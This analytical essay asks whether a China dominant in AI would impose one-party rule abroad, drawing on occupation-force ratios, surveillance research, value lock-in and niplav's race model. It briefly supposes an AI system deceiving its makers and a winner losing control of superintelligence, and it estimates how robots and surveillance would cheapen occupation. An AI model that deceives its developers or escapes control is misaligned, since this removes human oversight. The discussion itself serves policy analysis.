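S is the security the state gains by changing the country's institutions, and I is the value it places on seeing its own ideology adopted there. C is the cost of conquest, K is the cost of controlling the country afterwards, and B is the cost of the backlash, such as hostile alliances, lost trade and anger at home.

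The gains count only to the extent that the hegemon couldn't get them by threats. If a frightened elected government would already hand over exiles and close its AI laboratories, S is only the extra safety the Party would get by also ending elections.

Great powers impose new regimes mostly on weak states, which is odd by this rule because threats should work best against the weak. Melissa Willard-Foster, a political scientist, raises this puzzle in the Belfer Center's *Q&A with Melissa Willard-Foster*. She later analysed 133 regime changes for a book. According to the University of Vermont's *Toppling Foreign Governments* (2019), she argues that leaders who are weak both militarily and at home look as if they would take more resources to coerce than to overthrow.

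Iraq shows how this can happen. Saddam Hussein lost his main foreign backer when the Cold War ended, and he pretended to have weapons of mass destruction to deter Iran. Willard-Foster thinks no deal could have reassured the United States without endangering his rule. He needed either outside support or fearsome weapons to survive, and the Americans had no reason to support him.

An AI hegemon could probably have reached a settlement with Saddam Hussein. Its sensors and inspectors would have found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and it could easily have protected him from Iran. So AI would make bargains easier as well as conquest. If both took almost no effort, the choice between them would depend on what the hegemon wanted, not on which was easier.

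This scenario assumes that the dominant state could conquer others easily. It would also face less backlash, which has mostly come from rival powers, trading partners and the families of dead soldiers. A hegemon without rivals would face no hostile alliance, fighting with robots would leave no bereaved families at home, and automated factories would make foreign customers less important. Some Chinese citizens and officials might still disapprove, but the Party has long experience of managing disapproval.

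Rulers decide whether to invade based on how difficult they expect it to be, and they often underestimate the difficulty. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that Downes suspects interveners rely on bad information or on sources with a stake in the intervention, and that they focus on toppling a government without considering what comes next. Willard-Foster notes that exiled opponents of a regime have a strong incentive to promise an invader a warm welcome. The French expected a warm welcome when they tried to impose a monarchy on Mexico in the 1860s, but they left after five years. AI could give rulers better forecasts than exiles do. Better forecasts would have prevented some past invasions, but if AI had made it easy to control other countries, accurate forecasts would encourage rulers to invade.

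### The cost of controlling 50 million people

Controlling a country has often taken more resources than conquering it. Quinlivan (1995) argued in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* that the size of an occupying force depends on the number of inhabitants and hardly at all on the number of guerrillas, because the force has to watch and protect everyone. In Malaya in the 1950s and later in Northern Ireland, the British used about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. Indian forces fighting Sikh militants in Punjab used 5.7. In occupied Germany, where there was little resistance, the Americans planned a constabulary of 2.2 per 1,000, about the ratio of police to inhabitants in the United States when Quinlivan wrote.

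At 20 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, occupying a country of 50 million people, roughly the population of South Korea, would take a million personnel. If they serve six-month tours with a year in between, only a third of the force can be in the country at any time, so the occupier needs three million in total. China has about two million active troops. At the same ratio, controlling the 6.8 billion people who live outside China would take 136 million personnel at any one time. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

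The figure of 20 is a rule of thumb. Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010), in *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, studied 41 campaigns against insurgents and estimated a 50 percent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 inhabitants and a 75 percent chance with 40. For a population of 50 million, that means 800,000 or two million troops. They also counted stalemates as successes, which would not satisfy a hegemon that wanted a working one-party state. Other researchers doubt that troop numbers matter much. Three of the studies compared in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) found no significant relationship between troop density and the outcome. Another found a relationship, but no statistical support for 20 or any other benchmark.

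A million is still a reasonable starting point for estimating what automation might save. In the table below, the division of the million into tasks and all the savings are assumptions.

| Task | People needed without AI | With automated surveillance | With capable robots as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding and patrolling | 600,000 | 400,000 | 60,000 |
| Watching and identifying people | 150,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
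| Searches and arrests | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Supply and administration | 150,000 | 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 615,000 | 110,000 |
| Per 1,000 inhabitants | 20 | 12.3 | 2.2 |

Surveillance alone reduces the number of people needed by less than one might expect, because cameras can identify people but can't arrest them or guard a bridge. On these assumptions, robots that could do such work would lower the ratio needed in a hostile country to the one the Americans planned for a quiet country. The last two columns differ by 505,000 people. If a $20,000 robot replaced each of them, the robots would cost about $10 billion, or a thirtieth of China's annual military spending. China could afford the robots even if the job took ten times as many.

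The best evidence that AI can replace police comes from inside China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with records of what police forces bought. Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, which would distort a direct comparison of places with and without it, so the researchers looked at the effect of weather that tends to bring people out to protest. Such weather led to less unrest where police had already built up more facial-recognition AI, while AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference. Police forces that bought more facial-recognition AI also hired fewer officers afterwards, and more of their staff had skilled desk jobs.

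These police forces were working in their own country, with officers already in place, so a foreign occupier might save less. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet. In Xinjiang, a region of about 24 million people where the Party built its most intensive surveillance, it advertised around 100,000 new police and security jobs in a single year. The cameras and databases there produced more suspects for officers to question.

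A conqueror would at least not have to build its surveillance from nothing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems for surveillance and policing in countries from the United States to China, and one recurring feature is that authorities use administrative records for policing. A modern democracy already holds its citizens' photographs, addresses and tax records, which an occupier could take over in the first week. Sania and colleagues also write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, but they take this from earlier research and do not measure it.

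Automation would also make an occupier less dependent on local helpers. Almost two thirds of Britain's full-time force in Malaya were police and special constables, mostly local men, who could have refused orders or warned their friends. Automation could make imposed regimes last longer, too. Willard-Foster observes that an invader tends to lose interest once the threat that prompted the invasion has gone. She thinks the Soviets kept paying for Eastern Europe's communist regimes largely because of the Cold War. If control cost almost nothing, an imposed regime could survive for decades after the state that installed it had lost interest.

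But K in this example is mostly the cost of preventing resistance. A system like China's also needs party branches, judges, teachers and officials who do more than the minimum needed to avoid arrest. Robots could keep a Danish opposition party from meeting, but they could not make Danes run a convincing communist party. The hegemon might have to accept a superficial copy of its system or let AI do the officials' work, which would be closer to direct rule.

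### Why past restraint is weak evidence

If cost is what has held a state back, its restraint tells us little about what it would do once the cost fell. A short calculation shows how little. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that China would impose its system if it could. A state of that kind would usually hold back while it was weak, say with 80 percent probability. A contented state, one with no wish to impose its system, would hold back with 95 percent probability, since it might still intervene somewhere for other reasons. All three figures are assumptions. By Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, seeing China hold back changes the observer's estimate to

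(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 ≈ 27 percent

The whole record of restraint has lowered the estimate by about three percentage points. Ten quiet years would lower it to 7 percent if each year were an independent test, but the same weakness explains the restraint in all ten, so they should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

Observed behavior is more informative if a state that wanted to impose its system would have been unlikely to behave that way. The probabilities in the next table are again assumptions, and each row starts from 30 percent.

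| Observation | Probability if China would impose its system | Probability if China is contented | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds back while weak | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| It leaves elections alone in a weak neighbour such as Mongolia | 60% | 95% | 21% |
| It leaves elections alone in harmless, disarmed countries for ten years after victory | 20% | 95% | 8% |
| It ends elections in such a country within ten years of victory | 80% | 5% | 87% |

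The two observations that would change the estimate most could come only after the victory. Before then, internal documents might be more useful evidence than conduct, because officials have less reason to disguise their aims from one another. Suppose a leaked order to prepare one-party governments for distant democracies had a 10 percent chance of appearing if China planned to impose its system, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. Such a leak would raise the estimate from 30 to 81 percent. No such order has leaked, which lowers the estimate only to 28 percent.

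American policy toward Iraq shows how easily restraint can be mistaken for contentment. In 1991 the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait but left Saddam in power, and in 2003 it overthrew him. Willard-Foster argues that peace settlements often reflect what each side can do at the time rather than what it wants in the long run, so they collapse when capabilities change. In 1991 the Americans wanted Saddam gone but could not bear what removing him would have required. After the attacks of September 2001, the public was far more willing to fight.

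This argument means that China's quiet record can't do much to reassure someone who was worried, but it doesn't make imposition any more likely than the observer first thought. Most of the disagreement therefore has to be about the 30 percent, which depends on motives, and AI could change those too.

### A ruler with nothing to fear

A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to mind what his citizens thought of democracies such as Denmark. Facial recognition seems to have made organised opposition rarer. If better AI made it impossible, the Party could let people admire foreign elections without expecting them to act on that admiration.

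The Party could also gain this kind of safety at home, where it already has the police, records and cameras, before it conquered anyone. Each improvement in domestic control makes every foreign democracy a little less threatening, whereas converting Denmark would remove only one democratic example. A ruler who wanted security would therefore strengthen domestic control first, and S would already be smaller by the time he could impose his system on the rest of the world.

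Many older reasons for ruling foreigners would disappear as well. Past conquerors wanted farmland, labourers, taxes and conscripts. A hegemon with automated factories and a robot army would need none of these from Denmark. It might want minerals or sites for power stations, but it could demand or buy those without changing Denmark's constitution. It could safely ignore everything except a foreign laboratory building an AI or a weapon that might threaten it, and it could prevent that with a ban and inspections, the bottom rung of the ladder.

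The usual reply is that entrenched autocracies have rarely relaxed their control. Stalin was safer after 1945 than ever before, yet over the next few years he tightened censorship, campaigned against admiration for the West and banned marriages between Soviet citizens and foreigners. He seems to have seen soldiers who had been in Germany as a danger, although no group in the country could have challenged him.

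The historical record is biased, though, because an autocracy that relaxes often stops being one, and then nobody counts it among the entrenched autocracies. Taiwan's ruling party lifted martial law in 1987 and lost the presidency in 2000. Gorbachev relaxed Soviet controls, and the Soviet Union collapsed. So relaxation has been less rare than the reply implies, but rulers have also had good reason to think it dangerous. Perfect AI policing might remove that danger, which makes Stalin's case more important, because he tightened control when he had little to fear.

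A ruler who expects his system to last for centuries may care about very small risks. Suppose the example of free countries gives the Party's rule a 1 percent chance of ending each year, and AI policing cuts this to 0.1 percent. Over ten years the remaining risk is only about 1 percent, which hardly seems worth an invasion. Over a hundred years it is almost 10 percent, and over a thousand years it is 63 percent. If the Party could impose its system abroad with almost no effort or danger, and was planning for centuries, it might do so to remove even that small annual risk.

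*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Nobody can jail an AI agent or appeal to its conscience, so a ruler has little reason to rely on its loyalty. AI would also make many workers redundant, and they may turn against the state. Only the concern about redundant workers applies here, since the question assumes that the rulers control their AI. Unemployed people in Wuhan would have an obvious interest in a country where the unemployed could vote themselves a larger share of the wealth. The Party could probably calm them with generous payments, given how rich AI would have made it, but an autocracy that shared its wealth grudgingly would still have reason to worry about the comparison.

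A ban on rival weapons might also grow into mass surveillance. If a small group could build something dangerous in an ordinary office, inspectors would need to know what happened in every office, and they would end up watching most of the population. An elected parliament might then vote to expel the inspectors. The hegemon could prevent this by threatening the parliament without abolishing it, but an anxious ruler might prefer a government that could never hold such a vote.

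A ruler who is secure at home probably has less motive to convert distant democracies, even after accounting for these replies. Most of the replies apply only to a ruler who is unusually anxious or thinks very far ahead. Such rulers exist, however, and AI could make one ruler's personality matter much more than it does now.

### When one leader decides

The decision rule treats the hegemon as one person, which at present it isn't. Even a strong Chinese leader needs generals to carry out his orders, officials to run the provinces and senior colleagues who don't conspire against him. These are also the people most likely to remove him, so he cannot stray very far from what they will accept. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008.

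AI could free him from much of this. Lawfare points out that a largely automated police force needs far fewer people, so a commander has fewer officers to win over. The same would be true of an automated army. If the robots obeyed one man, he could decide whether to invade a country without the Politburo's consent.

If a Chinese leader no longer needed his colleagues, he could quickly drop party doctrine that now helps protect other countries. Non-interference restrains him partly because his colleagues learned it, built careers on it and could use a breach against him. Evidence about what "China" wants would also become less useful, since it mostly describes an organisation, and the decision would be made by one person whose private views may not appear in any of its documents.

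An all-powerful leader might treat foreigners badly or well. He might be vain, vengeful or convinced that he had found the right way for everyone to live. He might also be generous, since making foreigners healthier and richer would cost him almost nothing, or he might be bored by them. He might prefer being admired by free countries to ruling over conquered ones.

The risk grows over several reigns, though. Every new leader has to choose restraint again, while a single leader who imposes his system on other countries may leave behind a regime that lasts. If each leader independently had a 15 percent chance of wanting to impose the system abroad, the chance that at least one of five would want to is 56 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, because leaders usually choose successors who resemble them. AI-based medicine might also let one man rule for a very long time, which would extend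 the protection other countries get from a restrained leader but give them less hope of a better successor to an aggressive one.

Speed could make personal judgement even more important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade while people went on thinking at their usual pace. If the Cold War had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the American government would probably have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide. A leader who had just gained a decisive advantage, and feared that a rival might soon match it, could face similar pressure to act quickly. He might order the occupation of rival capitals before anyone had worked out what to do with them, and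 occupations are hard to end.

### If the dominance is only partial

All of this assumes that nobody can resist. It is easier to imagine China having the best AI and the strongest conventional forces while other states keep nuclear weapons that it can't reliably destroy. Amadori and colleagues describe why some people expect AI to overcome nuclear deterrence, but it would have to do so almost perfectly. If the United States launched 1,000 warheads in retaliation and Chinese defences stopped 99 percent of them, ten would still get through and could destroy ten Chinese cities, a loss that would outweigh any plausible gain from changing America's constitution.

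In such a world, conquering any of the eight other nuclear-armed states, or any ally they would credibly defend, would still bring unacceptable losses. Other countries might try to get nuclear weapons of their own. Japan and South Korea could probably build them within a few years, though a dominant China might attack them for trying. Backlash against China would matter again too, because countries it frightened could still form alliances with a nuclear power.

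But if China's dominance were only partial, it would still have a rival, and so a strategic reason to want reliable governments next door, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. A country without nuclear weapons or a committed protector, such as Mongolia, could then be in more danger than after a total victory, when nobody would be left to use its territory against China. The United States, by contrast, might have more to fear from total dominance.

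Technology might also spread too slowly to make control easy. Ding's research on earlier technologies suggests that armies and governments would need a long time to reorganise around AI, although better AI might shorten the process. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that progress will be fastest in fields that depend on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower where people must wait for expensive physical experiments. A state could therefore have excellent software for planning and surveillance years before it had robots that could search a house. China's strength in manufacturing might shorten that delay, since it already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. But factory robots work in places that engineers have arranged for them, unlike an occupied city.

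During those years China would have good surveillance but few capable robots, as in the middle column of the occupation table. On those assumptions it would need 615,000 people to hold a country of 50 million. It could deploy that many to one neighbour, at great expense. To hold the European Union, with about 450 million inhabitants, it would need more than five million, plus extra people to allow for rest between tours.

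## How much the hegemon's values would matter for the long-term future

An occupation of the European Union would harm about 450 million people. If the occupier then kept its power for thousands of years, its choices would affect far more people than were alive when it won, and most of them might live beyond Earth. So how a dominant China would treat Denmark is a different question from how good the distant future would be under its rule.

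### Why a victory could last

The effects of past conquests faded as successors changed course, officials misread their instructions, subjects revolted and defeated neighbours recovered. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AI could remove most of these causes of change. A ruler could record his values in great detail, or even store a digital copy of his mind, and keep many backups that computers would check against one another for errors. AI systems could consult the record whenever a new question came up, and they would not age or drift from it. If the institution that ran them also had overwhelming military power, nobody outside could interrupt it. The paper argues that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

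Lock-in is feasible, but a ruler might not want to bind his successors. The Chinese Communist Party, however, would have an obvious motive, because stored values that no later leader could change would protect it from a reformer like Gorbachev.

The first rules could also cover much more than today's world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid AI progress will force early decisions about the resources of space and the treatment of *digital beings*, meaning AI systems or simulated people whose welfare might matter morally. Either could be far larger than everything humans have governed so far. About one two-billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so whoever collected even a small part of the rest could support vastly more people, or digital beings, than live today.

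How much the hegemon's values would matter depends on how one counts future lives. Someone who cares mainly about the eight billion people alive today would give most weight to what happens to them, such as whether Uruguayans keep their elections. Someone who counts a future life as fully as a present one would give most weight to people not yet born, who would outnumber the living by 125 to one if there were a trillion of them.

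### What a closed but comfortable future would lose

Life under a lasting Chinese hegemony might be materially good for most people. AI could make them rich, and it could probably plan an economy well enough to avoid another Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that starved tens of millions of Chinese people. A ruler with nothing to fear might also relax some of his control. But average comfort alone is a poor way to judge the future, because that average could be high despite the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans. If few of the people who settled space belonged to minorities, persecution would hardly lower an average taken over trillions of later lives, and a people that had disappeared would no longer lower it at all.

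In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues that even a comfortable future could fall far short of the best one. "No Easy Eutopia", which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, treats the value of a future as several factors multiplied together. These might include how happy its inhabitants are, how many there are and whether its rulers are right about who counts morally. Because the factors multiply, a serious mistake on one can make the whole future much less valuable. A civilisation could be rich, peaceful and kind to humans and still lose most of its possible value by mistreating the digital minds that made up most of its population.

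Societies have usually discovered such mistakes through people most of their neighbours thought wrong or eccentric. Quakers petitioned the British Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, and Parliament abolished it in 1807. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, and other countries could see that no disaster followed. In both cases, people were free to organise around an unpopular idea, and some government was free to try it first.

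The Party restricts this kind of organising even when it agrees with the cause. It officially supports gender equality, yet in 2015 the police detained five feminists for over a month for planning to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. If a government treats independent organising itself as the threat, it also loses the warnings that organisers bring.

Autocracies can still make moral progress. The Chinese Communist Party's 1950 marriage law banned arranged marriage and concubinage, probably faster than a democracy could have. But Chinese writers had been attacking both customs in print for decades, when the state was too weak to control what they published. The Party could spread the idea quickly because these writers had already argued for it.

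Open argument doesn't guarantee progress either. Americans have argued freely about farm animals for half a century, and their farms still send more than nine billion chickens to slaughter each year. This is a discouraging precedent for digital minds, which would also be numerous, useful to their owners and unable to vote. America does only slightly better on this subject than China, which has no general law against cruelty to animals.

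In the past, being closed slowed a society's science, which gave its rulers a practical reason to tolerate some independent thought. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a regime can keep advancing its technology while its moral reflection decays. AI would make this easier because, if machines did the research, rulers could have excellent science without tolerating outspoken scientists.

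People can agree that value is a product of several factors and still disagree about how much it matters who wins. Suppose there are ten factors, and an American hegemon would achieve 70 percent of the possible value on each, while a Chinese one would achieve 60 percent. The American future would then be worth 2.8 percent of the best possible future, and the Chinese one 0.6 percent. The American future would be almost five times as good, but both would lose more than 97 percent of the possible value. A civilisation that kept correcting itself until it reached 95 percent on each factor would achieve 60 percent of the best possible future. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a winner's ability to discover its mistakes matters much more than the values it starts with.

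*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors only run from zero to one, so the model cannot represent a future worse than nothing. The objection is right, and it matters when comparing hegemons. A ruler who created huge numbers of suffering minds would do far more harm than one who left the galaxy empty. A closed society would be worse at preventing this, because people who learned of the suffering could not publicise it.

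### Whether reflection would bring rulers together

Starting values would matter less if careful thought led everyone to the same conclusions. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares a great future to an aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Great futures may likewise be rare among possible futures, but reachable if powerful people aim for one. A Chinese leader with no enemies, a very long life and brilliant AI advisers might come to aim for one as readily as an American leader in the same position.

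MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, doubt that people would come to share the same values and act on them without a deliberate effort. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If there isn't one, people who start with different values have no particular reason to end up in the same place. The authors therefore also consider whether groups that agree only partly could get close to the best future by trading with one another. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care only about wisdom could agree to build a society that had plenty of both.

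But trade needs at least two parties with something to offer. If a single ruler owned every data centre and every asteroid, people who cared about digital minds would have nothing to offer him. This counts against any lone hegemon, whatever its nationality. Trade can also be dangerous, because someone who knows what others most want to avoid can threaten to create it.

The ruler's personality would also matter. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into good and evil, and their willingness to use any means. It argues that many of them reject the idea that learning more should change their beliefs, so more time to think would not help. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who would in principle be open to reflection.

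Mao's Red Guards fit the description of fanatics well. Today's Chinese Communist Party fits it less well, since it has given up collective farming and let private businesspeople join, and it trades with governments it dislikes. This is a mild reason to think its leaders could change their minds.

A hegemon's leaders would still need someone to tell them when they were wrong. If a leader asked an AI system built to uphold core socialist values whether his own values were right, it would mostly repeat his doctrine. He could order an uncensored adviser, but he would do so only if he already suspected he needed one. An American president with a flattering AI would have much the same problem.

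A selfish ruler might do less damage in the long run than one who sincerely believes in a mistaken doctrine. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most people with purely selfish aims would be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas moral aims can use up any amount of resources. A vain, corrupt leader might therefore let other people have nearly everything once he had the luxuries he wanted, while a sincere believer would want to apply his doctrine everywhere.

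### If an American won instead

A Chinese hegemony looks better or worse depending on the alternative. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, begins with someone who is neither Chinese nor American asking why a foreigner should prefer an American victory.

Most replies that favour America concern its institutions. Voters, courts and a free press can restrain a president, and journalists are more likely to reveal a reckless AI project. One contributor points out that Americans would get several chances to change direction before anything became permanent, because they elect a president every four years. This is probably the best argument, because it doesn't require American leaders to be wiser or kinder than Chinese ones.

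Another contributor expects China to share the wealth from AI more equally, since American productivity has grown for decades while most of the gains have gone to the rich. The reply is that Xi has criticised "welfarism", and that in downturns his government has preferred supporting industry to giving households money. If AI took most people's jobs, American voters could also demand a share of the profits, and politicians would have to listen for as long as elections mattered. So it isn't clear that China would be more generous. Foreigners couldn't vote in either country, so they would have to hope that some Americans argued on their behalf.

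Sceptics reply that "America" would not win anything. Whoever held the White House or ran the leading laboratory would win, and might be just as tempted as a general secretary to keep power for good. The blogger niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, puts the chance of such a seizure of power at 35 percent. A simple formula shows how much this would reduce the difference between the two victories:

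difference = (chance that a victorious America stays open − chance that a victorious China opens up) × (value of an open future − value of a closed one)

On niplav's figure, America has a 65 percent chance of staying open. If China had a 10 percent chance of opening up, which is only an assumption, an open future would be 55 percentage points more likely after an American victory than after a Chinese one. If America's chance of staying open fell to 30 percent, the difference would be only 20 points. For people who want an open future, protecting American institutions could therefore be worth about as much as helping America win.

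The formula gives all closed futures the same value, though some would be better than others. An American autocrat might keep more of his country's habits of open argument than the Party would, or he might be more erratic. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case the winner's values would hardly matter.

People disagree about which country is more likely to keep control of superintelligence. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion asks which Chinese organisations test AI for dangerous abilities, as some Western ones do, and doubts that Chinese laboratories have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Another replies by citing a 2024 report by Concordia AI, which found that Chinese discussion of AI safety sometimes extends to human extinction, though it is less prominent than in America.

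The Party's habits could make it either more or less likely to lose control of its AI. A Party that distrusts every independent centre of power has good reason to distrust an AI it can't control, and it could stop a laboratory's work with a single order. But officials who bring bad news often suffer for it. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who found that a prized AI system was deceiving its makers might say nothing for fear of similar treatment.

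The assumption of victory leaves out this risk, but for someone deciding today which country should lead in AI, the risk may matter more than the leaders' values.

### niplav's model

niplav's post is one of the few attempts to put numbers on a future led by China. It asks whether America should race China to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. On niplav's scale, extinction is worth 0, and a future in which an international consortium built the AI without time pressure is worth 1. The averages of the main inputs are below, with the expected value that follows from multiplying the chance of survival by the value of surviving.

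| Scenario | Chance of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| America wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| America stays out and China builds the AI | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium builds the AI | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

niplav gives the Chinese future a fairly high value for several reasons. Avoiding extinction matters most, nearly all governments would probably do badly at deciding how to use space, and daily life for an average Chinese citizen doesn't seem terrible. The Carthaginians might have beaten the Romans, niplav adds, without making much difference to Europe today. But niplav is less certain about China than about America. If China won a race, about one in twenty of the surviving futures in the model would be worse than extinction. If America won, almost none would be.

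The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which means that a computer draws each input at random from a range of plausible values, many thousands of times, and averages the results. Racing comes out at 0.754 and staying out at 0.722. The difference is small and depends heavily on the inputs, as a rough recalculation from the averages shows:

| Inputs | Racing | Staying out |
|---|---|---|
| niplav's original inputs | 0.75 | 0.72 |
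| America would win 90% of races | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| A Chinese future is as good as an American one (0.95) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A Chinese future misses most of the value (0.20) | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Extinction risk is 60% with a race and 45% without | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The first change matters because America wins only about 53 percent of races in the original model. niplav draws the date when each country builds the AI separately from a wide range, with China only a year behind on average, so China often wins by chance. The same discoveries would probably speed up or delay both countries, so the leader would win more often than in the model. niplav admits that the model handles this badly.

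The last row uses risk estimates close to niplav's own. niplav chose the milder estimates to suit a typical reader, but thinks a race would make catastrophe considerably more likely. With the last row's estimates, staying out of the race is better even though China then builds the AI.

niplav also concludes that America should pursue the international consortium instead of racing if it has at least a 20 percent chance of bringing one about. The model implies a lower threshold. niplav tested only 10 and 20 percent, and the two options are equal at about 12 percent.

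The model doesn't estimate how much worse a Chinese future would be, because niplav had to assume the answer before running it. It does show how much conclusions about racing depend on that assumption. Someone who thinks open argument is essential to a good future might choose a value like 0.20, and someone who expects rulers to converge might choose 0.95. They would reach very different conclusions even if they agreed on every other input.

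### A survey about eternal punishment

Some of the worst possible futures would come from a ruler who wanted his enemies to suffer. *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of how many people might support this in principle. Of the 3,082 adults surveyed in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, the analysis included only the 1,084 who passed checks for honesty and attention. One question was whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two others were about building a system that would do the same.

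Respondents counted as consistent only if they agreed with such a statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. About 16 to 19 percent of the Chinese respondents met this standard, depending on the statement, compared with about 10 to 14 percent of the Americans. The Chinese share was higher even though far more Americans than Chinese belong to religions that teach that hell exists.

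There are several reasons to distrust the comparison:

- The authors recruited the main American sample through one survey company, Prolific, and the Chinese sample through another, Positly. The choice of company matters. Among Americans, 39 percent of Prolific's respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of Positly's.
- Many Chinese respondents seem to have answered carelessly. Before the authors removed the unreliable answers, a quarter of the Chinese sample said that at least 58 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. Afterwards the figure was 10 percent of humanity, which is still startling.
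- The samples may be too small. If each country supplied about 180 of the 1,084 people, the margin of error on the difference between China and America would be about seven percentage points, which is more than the difference itself.

The authors reply that careless people would rarely meet all three conditions. This is true of people who click at random. They would meet the conditions for a given statement only about 4 percent of the time, so random clicking would lower the Chinese figure. But "forever" was the last of eleven options, so someone who always agreed and always chose the last option would meet the conditions without having thought about hell.

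Even a perfect survey of the public would be weak evidence of which hegemon to fear, because a handful of leaders would make the decision and neither government has proposed eternal punishment. It is more useful to know that some people in every country surveyed say they want it. A ruler who shared their view and commanded an obedient AI could impose it without anyone else's help, whereas today it would take the cooperation of many people.

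### What surviving free countries would be worth

If a dominant China left Denmark, Canada and Uruguay free, those countries could keep trying different laws, and people who disliked one country could move to another. This would be worth a great deal to anyone who lived there. But if the hegemon kept the rest of the solar system for itself, all the free countries together would have less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, and their citizens might make up a similarly tiny share of all the minds that ever existed.

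Even the mildest demand on the ladder could have this effect. A ban on rival military and AI programmes would probably rule out independent settlement of space as well, because a ship that could divert an asteroid could also aim one at Beijing. China could leave every Danish law untouched and still exclude Danes from nearly everything outside the Earth's atmosphere. The three outcomes therefore differ much more on Earth than beyond it:

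| Outcome | What survives on Earth | Who decides about space and digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| China imposes its system | Little open argument anywhere | The hegemon |
| China demands deference | Elections and local laws, with limits on speech about China | The hegemon, unless it shares |
| China leaves others alone | Elections, free speech and places to emigrate to | The hegemon, unless it shares |

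Free countries could still matter in the long run as a source of ideas. In the eighteenth century, French censors banned many of the books that later made France famous. Printers in Amsterdam, Geneva and Neuchâtel produced them anyway, and smugglers carried them across the border. These places could not have resisted the French army for long, but they influenced what educated people in Europe's strongest monarchy thought. Similarly, if China were dominant, Danish philosophers might work out that a certain kind of digital mind feels pain and persuade someone in Beijing.

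The French censors were much easier to evade than a Party with AI would be. But the smugglers also had help from inside the government. In 1752 Malesherbes, the official in charge of the book trade, warned the editor of the *Encyclopédie* that the police were about to seize his papers, and offered to hide them in his own house. Foreign ideas might get past even perfect censorship if one powerful official were curious enough to let them in.

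For this reason, limits on speech, the third rung, may matter more for the distant future than who holds elections. China's present demands mostly concern subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and its own leaders, which a Canadian philosopher can avoid. But if China's economy came to depend on digital workers, a Canadian campaign for their rights would be an attack on the regime, and Beijing might well call it interference. The hegemon could then forbid outside criticism on the subject where it most needed to hear it. Canada would still hold elections, but its freedom would help those workers little more than one-party rule would.

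A grant of resources in space would help free countries more than any promise about constitutions. One percent of the Sun's output is more than 20 million times what reaches the Earth, and a hegemon that kept the other 99 percent would give up little. Free countries could use that energy to support enormous populations under their own laws, and they would have something to trade with. But *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics with only 1 percent of the reachable universe could also cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

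A hegemon that granted such a share could also take it back. The share would be safer if defence turned out to be much easier than attack over interstellar distances, which *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers plausible. But the Party would then have good reason to stop exiles from leaving, since it would presumably know that China might never be able to silence their colony once they had reached another star.
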